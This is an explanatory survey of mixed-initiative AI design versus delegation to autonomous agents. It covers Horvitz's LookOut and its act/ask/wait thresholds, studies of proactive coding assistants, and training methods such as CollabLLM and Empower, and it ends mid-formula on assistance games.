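# Mixed-initiative design as an alternative to autonomous agents for keeping humans in control

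## What mixed-initiative design is and what it is compared with

Mixed-initiative design divides a task between a person and an AI system so that either can take the lead, while the person still decides what the finished work will be. The usual alternative is delegation, in which the person gives a goal to an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out many steps by itself. The person then approves the agent's actions or checks the result. Researchers in human-computer interaction have compared the two approaches since the 1990s.

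Consider a biologist who needs a grant proposal. She can write it by hand, in an ordinary word processor, in which case she takes every step and settles every sentence. Or she can use a writing tool that suggests an ending for a paragraph, or points out that the budget has no line for equipment. The tool sometimes moves first, but nothing enters the proposal until she accepts it, so she remains the author for as long as she actually weighs the suggestions. (If she starts accepting all of them by reflex, she stops being the author, though nothing in the software has changed.)

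She might instead work with an agent that shows her its planned steps: reading the funder's criteria, summarising earlier studies, drafting the aims and working out the budget. She strikes out one step, writes the aims herself and hands back the rest. The agent holds the initiative for long stretches, but she can take over partway through, and she is the author of the parts she has decided. Or she can type a paragraph of instructions, leave, and come back to a complete draft that needs only her approval. In that case, the agent has chosen the structure, emphasis and wording.

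Initiative, in these examples, means taking the next step in a task without being told to. Authorship means having decided the content and form of a piece of work, not just having requested or approved it. The suggesting tool and the shared plan are both mixed-initiative designs, whereas the agent that delivers a finished draft is an example of delegation. The border between them is not sharp, because people can recover some authorship by editing what an agent delivers. A biologist who rewrites half of the draft recovers far more than one who reads it and clicks "approve". In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a study of people who write with AI, writers often described having the final editorial say as an important point of control.

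Initiative is also different from autonomy, a distinction Weiss (2026) draws in *Human-AI Collaboration*. Autonomy is the degree to which a system works independently, and it grows with the size of the task the person assigns. A spelling checker has plenty of initiative, because it underlines words without being asked, but almost no autonomy. Autonomy is arguably the greater threat to authorship, because the biologist remains in charge of her proposal even if the system makes a hundred unrequested comments, but may not if it works unattended for a long stretch.

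### The debate over direct manipulation and agents

The idea grew out of a debate about what computer interfaces should become, held at two conferences and published as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which users change a visible object by dragging or editing it instead of describing the change to the system. Actions are quick, small and reversible, and the display responds within about a tenth of a second. One of his examples plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days they had waited for a decision on their treatment. His team saw odd lines of points and suspected a bug, but when they clicked on the points they found a group of drug arrests from a single county on a single day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an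 agent to anticipate everything people notice this way. He was more concerned about responsibility. He believed that people who understand the display and feel in control will answer for their decisions, and that they want to feel they did the job themselves.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, argued for software agents, which learn a user's interests and act on them while the user does something else. In Kasbah, a system from her group, a user could tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD within two months, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9, and the agent would do the haggling. Maes argued that people had more and more to keep track of, that many had little training, and that the Web was too changeable and disorderly for any single display. At some point, she held, an overloaded person has to delegate. She also said that even a perfect interface for repairing a car engine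 would not make her want to repair it.

Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than their billing as opponents suggested. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary, since users must be able to bypass the agent, and she said an agent's interface has to provide understanding and control. Shneiderman replied that he might have written that slide himself. Much of their remaining disagreement came from the users they had in mind. Shneiderman was thinking of trained professionals with well-organised data, and Maes of casual users of the Web. Maes had also chosen applications in which mistakes do little harm, because she expected that agents which always get things right would be very hard to build. Her argument therefore applies less well to grant proposals, where a false claim can lose a laboratory its funding, than to film recommendations, where a mistake wastes an evening.

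In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed designing automation and direct manipulation together from the start. He tested this in LookOut, an addition to the Outlook email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want an appointment, then acted, asked or waited depending on the expected benefits and drawbacks. To act, it opened the calendar and filled in an entry for the user to correct and save. If it could not determine the hour, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Several of the paper's twelve principles concern control. Users should be able to start and end automated help easily, reject a wrong guess with little effort, and refine an imperfect result.

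More recently, *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed-initiative interaction as an arrangement in which either the human or the AI can initiate an action, and control shifts with context and capability instead of being fixed beforehand. This definition doesn't require the person to be the author of the result. The question of authorship barely arose for LookOut, because a calendar entry has hardly any content to decide. It does arise for a proposal, a story or software, where keeping the person as the author is an additional requirement that the designer has to meet deliberately.

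Within human-computer interaction, research on creativity support tools, which help people explore, invent or make things, has taken this requirement most seriously. Shneiderman (2007), in *Creativity Support Tools*, contrasted them with productivity tools such as airline booking systems, which companies could judge by time per task, cost per transaction and number of errors. Discovery and design have vaguer requirements and no such obvious measures of success. Good tools for this work let users produce many alternatives quickly, return to earlier versions and keep a history of what they tried. Shneiderman compared such tools to telescopes and microscopes, and insisted that the users do the creating.

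That conviction has shaped the evidence. *Beyond Productivity* (Cox, Djernæs and van Berkel, 2025) reviews 173 evaluations of creativity support tools from 2015 to 2024. It excludes tools whose output the user never edits and studies of automation in which people only verify the result. These limits are reasonable for a review of creative tools, but they exclude delegation almost by definition, so the 173 studies cannot show whether a person working with a support tool does better than an agent whose work a person checks.

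### What a designer can automate

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single scale of autonomy, from manual to automatic, with four scales, one for each kind of function a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can set each function anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, so one system can have four different settings. The scheme applies to the grant proposal roughly as follows.

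| Way of writing the proposal | Gathering information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Tool that suggests | Mostly person | Shared | Person | Mostly person |
| Agent that shares its plan | Mostly agent | Shared | Shared; person can overrule | Mostly agent |
| Agent that delivers a draft | Agent | Agent | Agent; person approves at the end | Agent |

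Authorship depends mainly on how much of the decision-making is automated. An agent could search a thousand papers and format every reference while the biologist still decides what the proposal argues, and she would remain largely its author. But whoever selects and summarises the information also narrows her choices. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can add new demands for coordination. For example, the biologist now has to read and correct the agent's plan, a job she did not have when she wrote without an agent. They therefore proposed judging a design first by its effects on human performance, and then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

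### Directing, noticing and stopping

Human control is a person's ability to direct the work, notice when it goes wrong, and stop or correct it. A design can support one of these abilities well and another badly.

Suppose the biologist directs the work by editing the agent's plan until it is exactly what she wants. If the agent then misreports an earlier study while following the plan, she may never notice, because the plan looks as good as before. Or she may see the agent enter a wrong budget figure in the funder's online form but have no way to interrupt before the form is submitted. In the 1997 debate, Shneiderman raised the reverse failure, in which people can stop a system but cannot tell whether they should. He pointed to aircraft cockpits and nuclear plant control rooms, where operators tend to switch off an automatic system when they are unsure what it will do. In an emergency, they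 may switch off something that would have helped.

Delegation makes it hardest for people to notice problems. Weiss argues that people who hand over a task lose oversight because they stop engaging with how the output is produced and may simply accept it. Weiss suggests reviewing at least a sample of the outputs. The argument is based on recurring design problems and includes no measurements, so experiments are still needed to show how much oversight people lose.

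### How studies measure the outcome

Studies of quality usually rely on judges. For example, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people for new uses of car sensors and had automotive industry experts rate the ideas. Creativity researchers generally look for originality and appropriateness, which covers whether an idea is feasible and useful.

Idea diversity is how different a group's ideas are from one another. Maier and colleagues measured it by converting each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then comparing the lists. Because diversity is a property of the whole group, a tool can improve each person's idea while making the ideas more alike. This would matter more to a funder with two hundred proposals to read than to any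 one applicant.

Two further measures concern the person's experience. Decision agency is the sense of controlling how the work proceeds, and psychological ownership is the sense that the finished work is one's own. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), an experiment on preparing for a negotiation, measured each with three questions on a seven-point scale. For agency, participants rated how much they controlled the process, how freely they could use, revise or ignore suggestions, and how much the system constrained them. For ownership, they rated how much the preparation felt like their own work, how responsible they felt for its content, and how much it reflected their own reasoning. In a more detailed questionnaire in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), people rate ownership and control separately for their idea, style, process and final result.

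Neither feeling is the same as authorship, which is a fact about who decided what. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) cites research in which people claimed authorship of AI-generated text without feeling that it was theirs. But the feeling of ownership seems to depend partly on who made the decisions. In the survey in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), respondents compared a task they felt they owned with one they did not, and explained the difference largely by who had led the process. Skill mattered less than one might expect, since only 42% were sure they could have done the high-ownership task without AI, compared with 63% for the low-ownership task. The survey relied on recollections, so it cannot establish that making decisions causes the feeling.

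User experience is also not a reliable measure of performance. Luo and colleagues had 66 people solve sliding-block puzzles in which every second, and every move by the AI, cost them money. In one condition, participants pressed a button to get help. In the other, they set in advance how long they could sit idle before help arrived automatically. Performance was about the same, but participants with the timer rated the AI more highly, even when they had little money left. This matters when reading the older literature, because Cox and colleagues found that 90% of their 173 evaluations measured user experience and only 54% measured the quality of the work. Just 15% measured benefits to the users themselves, such as learning, and 84 of the studies included usability questions written specifically for that study.

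The most direct measure of oversight is the share of errors caught. Researchers plant errors in a piece of work and count how many a person finds. For example, a reader who flags four of ten false statements has caught 40%. A fair test also includes a count of the true statements the reader flags by mistake, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error.

To compare results across such different scales, researchers convert them into effect sizes, which they write as *d* or *g*:

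*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average, and *g* is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. If proposals score 60 points on average with a standard deviation of 10, a tool that raises the average to 65 has an effect of 0.5. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means the average user of the tool scores higher than about 69% of the people who work without it.

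These measures make it possible to test whether keeping authorship with the person improves results. The answer depends partly on the comparison. A person with AI may do better than the same person alone (augmentation) but worse than the AI alone, in which case there is no synergy. People bring knowledge that a model lacks, and their differences keep ideas varied. But they are also slow, and they can overrule a system that was right.

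Whether it improves oversight is a separate question from whether it improves the work. Someone who has decided how a budget fits together should be quicker to notice a wrong figure in it, although writers are also known to miss their own mistakes. The biologist might write a weaker proposal with the suggesting tool than the agent would have produced, and still be the only one to notice that it promises an experiment her laboratory cannot perform.

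## When a system should act, ask or wait

A tool that can take the initiative needs a way to choose when to take it. Drafting a missing budget line for the biologist at a good moment saves her a few minutes, but doing so while she is halfway through a difficult sentence may make her lose the sentence. Horvitz treated the choice as a decision under uncertainty, in which the system compares the user's expected gain from each option. He tested the idea in LookOut, an email scheduling assistant. LookOut never became a product, according to a lecture by Mutlu in *AI as Design Material*, but Gmail and Google Calendar now pick events out of email in much the same way.

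### From an email to a decision

When the user opens a message, LookOut reads the header, subject and body, which form the evidence, E. A classifier then estimates p(G|E), the probability that the user has the goal G, looking at the calendar or scheduling an appointment, given that evidence. Horvitz first trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It kept learning from whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message. An email that ends "shall we grab lunch tomorrow?" would presumably get a high probability, and a newsletter that mentions a conference in May a lower one.

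LookOut does nothing when the probability that the user wants an appointment is low, and asks the user when it is middling. When the probability is high, it works out the details without asking, starting from the date of the message, so "tomorrow" in an email sent yesterday means today.

To set the boundaries between these options, the designer gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. Writing *p* for p(G|E), the expected utilities are:

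EU(act) = *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(ask) = *p* × u(ask, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(ask, unwanted)

EU(wait) = *p* × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(wait, unwanted)

The system takes whichever option has the highest value. Each equation is a straight line in *p*, so the best option changes only where two lines cross. Setting the equations for a cautious option and a bolder one equal, and solving for *p*, gives the crossing point:

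threshold = *L* / (*L* + *B*)

*L* is what the bolder option loses if the user does not want the service, and *B* is what it gains if she does. Between waiting and acting, *L* is u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted), and *B* is u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). A system should therefore need much stronger evidence to act when a mistake would do serious harm than when a missed chance would. Mutlu gives the example of a watch that calls the emergency services 60 seconds after it detects a fall. By this formula the watch's threshold should be low, although Mutlu describes it as high, because a needless call is embarrassing and a missed one may be fatal.

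### A worked example

A designer might assign the following utilities, which are illustrative and do not come from LookOut. Waiting has some value even when the user wants an appointment, because she can still open the calendar herself.

| Option | Appointment wanted | Not wanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 | *p* |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.15*p* |
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.5*p* |

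Asking instead of waiting loses 0.2 if she wants nothing and gains 0.45 if she wants something, so the first threshold is 0.2 / 0.65, or about 0.31. Acting instead of asking loses 0.7 or gains 0.15 in the same two cases, so the second threshold is 0.7 / 0.85, or about 0.82. If the system couldn't ask, it would have a single threshold at 0.6. At that point acting and waiting are each worth 0.6, and asking is worth 0.79.

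Two changes show how sensitive these boundaries are. If a wrong action is easy to undo, its utility rises from 0 to 0.6. If instead the user is tired of questions, both utilities of asking fall by 0.15, while those of acting keep their original values.

| Situation | Wait | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | below 0.31 | 0.31 to 0.82 | above 0.82 |
| Wrong action easy to undo | below 0.31 | 0.31 to 0.40 | above 0.40 |
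| User tired of questions | below 0.54 | 0.54 to 0.65 | above 0.65 |

If both changes apply at once, asking is never the best option. Fatigue alone would have the same effect if it subtracted 0.19 instead of 0.15. This matters for agents that request approval for every action, because the requests can cause the fatigue. A designer who wants fewer interruptions may gain more from building a good undo function than from improving the classifier, at least for reversible actions, which do not include submitting a grant application.

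The designer here assigned a value to asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that calculates this value. The assistant lists several things the user might have meant and weights them by plausibility. It then simulates the answer to a possible question, revises the weights, and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks only if that improvement outweighs the downside of asking. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action, however uncertain the assistant is about what the user meant.

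In a test of household planning, this method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct an answer, asking first often had no advantage over acting and being corrected, as in the second row of the table. Ordinary reasoning models adapted badly, and generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort rose. But a language model played the users in these tests, so the experimenters chose the penalty for interrupting someone.

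The code editor Cursor already uses a simpler version of the rule at large scale, with no option to ask, to learn when to suggest a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified account in which the model's reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, which is again *L* / (*L* + *B*). The company reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Acceptance is a convenient measure of utility but a doubtful measure of authorship, because the model gets the same reward whether the programmer read the code or accepted it by reflex.

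### The twelve principles

The calculation is only one part of Horvitz's proposal. Mutlu sorts his twelve principles under four questions for a designer:

| Question | Principles |
|---|---|
| Is it worth acting? | Offer automation with real value; weigh expected costs and benefits |
| Does the system know enough? | Allow for uncertainty about goals; ask about the important uncertainties; make the service less precise when less certain |
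| Is the timing right? | Consider the user's attention; keep poor guesses cheap; behave in socially appropriate ways |
| Can the user stay in control? | Make help easy to start and stop; let users refine results; remember recent interactions; keep learning from observation |

Horvitz logged how long several users spent on a message before opening LookOut by hand. This time increased with message length, following an S-shaped curve that eventually levelled off. LookOut used the curve to delay its offers, and could also fit a curve to an individual user. A high *p* is not enough reason to interrupt, because someone who certainly wants an appointment may still want to finish reading first.

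When a system has weak evidence of what the user wants, it can still be useful by doing less. A calendar system that shows the right week instead of guessing an hour gives the user less help, but it also causes her less trouble if she wanted something else. Horvitz argued that doing less, correctly, can save people from having to undo a bad guess. Even when LookOut guessed wrongly, it usually left the user near the right place in the calendar.

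Easy dismissal has a similar effect. In one LookOut mode, an animated character asked aloud whether the user wanted an appointment, and the user could dismiss it by saying "not now" or "go away" or by closing the message. If the user didn't answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It stayed longer when the probability that the user wanted help was higher, or when it heard the user say "hmm". In manual mode, users could have LookOut put a red check mark on its icon whenever it would otherwise have acted, and could point at the icon to see what it would have done. Mutlu treats limiting the disruption from poor guesses as a matter of timing, but in LookOut it had as much to do with control.

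### Experiments on the timing of help

Horvitz's paper does not compare people working with and without LookOut. Later experiments have tested the timing of help more directly, though early and late help usually differ in content too. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem in a sliding-block experiment by using the same algorithm to supply optimal moves whether participants pressed a button for help or an idle timer triggered it. Participants paused for an average of 4.7 seconds before help came with the button and 7.3 seconds with the timer.

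The case for the timer is weaker than the general result suggests. Its users rated the AI's helpfulness 5.0 out of 7, against 4.1 for the button, but the difference was statistically significant only after adjusting for how often people used help or how far they got. Preferences also varied with how people worked. In a third group, which had no AI, ten of the twelve people who planned their moves said they would want help only on request, while five of the nine who relied on trial and error would have liked help to be triggered by failed attempts.

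Studies of programmers suggest that a pause is an unreliable signal unless the user has chosen what it means. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025), 18 programmers used three versions of an assistant, one that only responded and two that also stepped in unprompted. The designers had expected long pauses to signal low mental workload, but the programmers were often thinking hard. Written comments were also ambiguous, since some people meant them as instructions and others as notes to themselves. Stepping in between subtasks worked best, and programmers engaged with 67% of interventions made when they had just run the program. However, the assistant responded so often to completed blocks of code that people ignored about half of those messages.

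Of 398 unprompted interventions, 53% led to useful engagement, 12% were disruptive and 35% went unanswered. On a seven-point scale, participants rated disruption at 1.6 for the version that only responded to prompts, 4.6 for the plain unprompted version and 3.8 for the one with a visible cursor. The difference between the last two ratings was not statistically significant. Time to finish the tasks did not differ significantly among the three versions.

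Professional developers showed a similar preference for boundaries in their work. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day field study of an assistant in the editors that 15 developers used for their work. The developers engaged with 52% of its offers to review code they had just committed (saved as a finished unit of work). When the assistant followed up after a developer had declined one of its edits, they engaged with 31% of the follow-ups and dismissed 62%. One developer said the follow-ups felt like advertising. The two kinds of offer differed in more than timing, however, because one was to review finished work and the other was another attempt at a rejected edit. The number of active machines also fell from 18 to 8 during the study.

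Both studies found that people took less time to deal with suggestions they had not requested. In the field study, developers took an average of 45 seconds, compared with 101 for requested suggestions. Pu and colleagues found 19 to 20 seconds, compared with 35. Both teams take this as a sign that the help suited the moment. That is plausible, but people may also have checked the unrequested suggestions less carefully. Some of the programmers in Pu and colleagues' study worried that they no longer understood their own code, and the researchers observed that convincing-looking suggestions tempted participants to accept them and move on.

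Unprompted suggestions can improve people's work but still be unwelcome if they come too often. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave 65 students programming tasks with an ordinary chat assistant and with one of three assistants that made unprompted suggestions. All three raised the share of tests the students' code passed, by 12% to 18%. Between 80% and 90% of students preferred the two versions that made fewer suggestions to ordinary chat, but only 47% preferred the third, which waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20 and offered five at a time instead of three. The third version also lacked some of the instructions that guided the other two, so frequency may not explain the whole difference. The gain in tests passed may not come from the unprompted suggestions either, because all three assistants could see the student's code and the ordinary chat assistant could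 not.

Over a whole project, the best time for help depends on what the help is for. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) reports an experiment in which some creative teams had AI early, while they searched for ideas, and others had it late, while they chose among them. Average creativity ratings were 4.88 with early access, 4.52 with late access and 4.39 without AI. Early and late teams each asked about 14 or 15 questions, so the late teams' lower ratings were not simply due to using the AI less. Teams with access throughout did only as well as those with early access.

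However, some evidence suggests that people learn more when help comes later. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) summarises earlier work in which late access gave better results than early access in mathematics education, and better results than continuous access in creative writing. Students who attempted the problems first did better on a later test. A system designed to maximise the quality of a student's current work would therefore offer help at a different time from one designed to maximise the student's later ability. The expected-utility rule can be used for either aim, but the designer has to choose one before setting the numbers.

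### Where the rule breaks down

Those numbers are mostly guesses. LookOut came with default utilities and let users change them or set the two thresholds directly, but few people could say whether an unwanted question is worth 0.7 or 0.55 to them. In the worked example, that difference decides whether the system should ask or wait at a probability of 0.4. The probability can also be wrong. If a classifier reports 0.85 for messages where only 70% of users want an appointment, LookOut will act when it should have asked. Data from real use could correct such errors, but the evidence on systems that offer help unprompted comes mainly from constructed examples, replayed data and short simulations, according to the review *Proactive Service Agents* (2026). The review calls for measuring what an intervention adds compared with staying silent, which acceptance rates do not measure.

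The utilities also change from minute to minute. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, and less when there is plenty of room on the screen. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, which lowers the threshold for acting. These shifts could be large. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. The penalty for asking should therefore vary with the task.

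The basic equations oversimplify waiting. A system that waits can still ask later, perhaps with better evidence, and can often do other work in the meantime. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that several recent frameworks predict that the value of a question depends on when an agent asks it, but that they don't measure the effect. Horvitz suggested making utilities depend on time, but a designer would then have to guess many more numbers.

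The rule also applies to one system at a time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. An agent that lacks a detail can search old records, continue with other work or ask the person. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that the records hold the answer, and a search finds a recorded answer 50% of the time, the first search has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance.

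An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits for an answer. But one agent's question may delay the person's answer to another agent, and Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that treats each task separately can always be optimal. In simulations where the person always answered correctly, their coordinated policy incurred penalties 18% to 31% lower on average than three standard rules for when to ask.

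A more basic omission is that the rule counts the value of having the task done but not the value of doing it oneself, unless a designer adds that. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, some of the people who solved puzzles without AI cared about doing it themselves. One said that hints take away the satisfaction of solving the puzzle, and participants estimated that they would need to control more than 80% of the moves to feel they had accomplished something.

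Suppose the biologist wants help with a paragraph about earlier studies but also wants to decide what it argues. To account for this, a designer could start from the original utilities and lower the value of acting when she wants help by 0.2, to 0.8. Asking, at 0.85, is then better than acting even if the system is certain that she wants the paragraph, so the system should never write one without asking.

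If she values doing the writing herself, the same 0.2 must also be subtracted from the value of asking when she wants help, because saying yes hands over the writing too. The system should then wait until the probability reaches about 0.44, rather than 0.31, and still act above 0.82. This second change protects her less than expected because it lowers the value of asking and acting by the same amount, so the threshold between them doesn't move. A designer would have to find out which of the two she cares about, and people differ. One programmer in Pu and colleagues' study felt less ownership the more the assistant did unprompted, while another was not emotionally attached to the code and saw little difference between typing it and asking the AI to type it.

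## Training models to work with a person

Thresholds for acting and asking have a limited effect, because one of the strongest tendencies a system's language model gets from training is to answer at once. If the biologist types "write the aims of my proposal", a model will usually write some aims, although it doesn't know which funder she is applying to or what she hopes to find out. Several research groups have tried to train models that ask questions, hold back, or work out the goal as they go.

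### Why models answer instead of asking

Developers often finish a model's training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies to a message, a second model learns to predict which replies they prefer, and the developers adjust the first model until its replies score well. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that RLHF discourages clarifying questions because the score covers a single reply. The benefit of a question comes only later, when the user's answer leads to a better draft.

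*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library. One reply is a complete function that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. Another reply asks about such details first. The replies were scored in two ways, and training on either score would not teach a model to ask. A language model rated the complete function more helpful. A test of correctness gave both replies zero, because the function was wrong and the question contained no code.

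Telling a model to ask more questions works poorly. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to do this either asked about every query or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. Their training method therefore uses two rewards. The first is larger when the user's answer makes the correct solution more probable, according to a fixed reference model. The second is a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the query was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask.

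### Scoring the whole conversation

CollabLLM, the method Wu and colleagues developed, scores a reply by what happens after it. The model writes a candidate reply, and a second language model, playing a user with a particular goal, carries on the conversation for a few turns. The method then scores the whole conversation, repeats the simulation to get an average, and trains the model towards replies with high averages:

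MR(*m* | *h*, *g*) = E[*R*(*h* + *m* + *f* | *g*)]

*R* = *S* − min(λ × tokens, 1) + *J*

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *m* the candidate reply, *f* a simulated continuation and *g* the user's goal, which the assistant cannot see. *S* measures how well the final result meets the goal, for example whether a program passes its tests. The middle term penalizes the conversation's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and λ sets the size of the penalty. *J* is a score from 0 to 1 that another language model gives for qualities such as interactivity.

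Suppose λ is 0.0002 and the biologist wants her aims written (the numbers are illustrative). If the model drafts them at once, she spends several turns correcting it. The conversation runs to 3,000 tokens, the result scores 0.5 and the judge gives 0.4 for interactivity, for a total of 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.3. If the model first asks who the funder is, the conversation takes 2,000 tokens, the result scores 0.7 and the judge gives 0.8, for a total of 0.7 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.1. Asking scores 0.8 higher, but half of that advantage comes from interactivity and only a quarter from a better result. In the NLTK example, the question scored well above the finished function once the simulation ran two or three turns ahead.

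Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. They built three test tasks in which the assistant had to help the simulated user write a document resembling an existing article, solve a programming problem, or solve a hard mathematics problem. The table shows the version that produced their headline figures.

| Task | Measure | Original model | Original model, instructed to ask | CollabLLM |
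|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Similarity to the target article (BLEU, 0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming | Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics | Correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The trained model outperformed the instructed model by an average of 18.5% in relative terms, but it still failed on more than 80% of the programming and mathematics problems. It also wrote 8% to 18% less text per conversation. Interactivity rose by 46%, which is less impressive than it sounds because the training reward included a score for interactivity.

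In a study with real users, 201 people recruited online wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing over at least eight turns with one of the three assistants. Of those who used CollabLLM, 57% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% of those who used the original model. CollabLLM users also spent 10% less time than users of the original model and 16% less than users of the instructed one. One user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". But participants rated their own documents, so the study doesn't show whether other readers would have preferred the ones written with CollabLLM.

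The training also produced unnecessary questions. On a set of questions about short texts, a version of CollabLLM trained only on programming asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also did so for 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. GPT-4o asked far less often, on 15% of the ambiguous questions and 4% of the clear ones, but was more selective. The penalty for length does little to prevent needless questions, because a short question can interrupt the biologist as badly as a long one.

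### Leaving the choices to the programmer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes Empower, a coding assistant that doesn't ask the programmer questions. It types what she would predictably have typed next and stops where she has a choice to make. It doesn't require information about her goal or ratings from anyone.

The method is based on empowerment, a measure of how much influence someone's actions have on what happens later. A person in a corridor with one exit has little of it, and a person at a crossroads has more. Formally, empowerment is a mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a programmer about to type the next token, Ellis and colleagues define it as

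*I*(next token; later text | text so far) ≤ *H*(next token | text so far)

where *H*, the entropy, is the uncertainty about the next token. If that token is almost certain, typing it has hardly any influence on the rest of the program, so the programmer loses little by letting the assistant do it. The inequality runs in one direction only. A token can be hard to predict and still matter very little, as when a programmer picks a name for a variable.

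To build the training data, the researchers cut each program at a random point and look at the text that actually follows. A language model estimates how probable this text is, and the assistant learns to write the longest stretch of *i* tokens for which

−log₂ P(next *i* tokens | text so far) < η

This means that the product of the token probabilities must stay above 2^−η. If η is 1, the threshold is 0.5, and four tokens might work out as follows:

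| Token | Probability | Product so far | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Assistant |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.86 | Assistant |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.77 | Assistant |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Programmer |

Since the product can only fall, the rule also limits length. If every token had a probability of 0.95, the assistant would stop after thirteen tokens, even though none of them involved a real choice.

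Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant on solutions to 4,138 programming-contest questions. A language model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the solutions and also played the programmer in simulated tests on 554 other problems. The simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems with help from an Empower-trained Llama 3.1 8B as with the best alternative.

In a small user study, 18 programmers each attempted one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One was Empower and the other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen said they would rather use Empower. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, though that split could easily arise by chance. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's. But Empower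 made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so people accepted fewer of them in total, roughly 17 compared with 21. They later deleted about 10 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower and 13 with the other assistant.

Empower's suggestions were also only about half as long, so people may have liked it just because it wrote less. In the simulations, an untrained assistant with a limit of 10 tokens had a similar acceptance rate in some cases but solved fewer problems, which suggests that stopping in the right place matters too. The assistant in the human study was also set to stop much less readily than the one in the simulations. It used an η of 4 (a threshold of about 0.06) and would have written all four tokens in the table. The simulations used an η of 0.32 (a threshold of about 0.8), so the assistant would have stopped after two.

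The main difficulty for authorship is that "predictable" means predictable to a language model, which predicts what people usually write. Most grant proposals justify their sample size in much the same way, so an assistant of this kind would complete that paragraph for the biologist. If she would have written it differently herself, the assistant would have made that choice for her, and she might not notice. Ellis and colleagues tested only programming contest problems and leave other kinds of programming, and writing, to future work.

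### Learning the goal while helping

Empowerment is a stand-in for a goal the assistant doesn't know. An assistance game represents the goal explicitly, as something the person knows and the assistant has to discover. In the version Laidlaw and colleagues use, a person *H* and an assistant *R* act in the same environment and share a reward that depends on a parameter θ, the goal. Both want the highest value of

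*J* = E[Σ γ^(*t*−1) *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜᴴ, *a*ₜᴿ; θ)]

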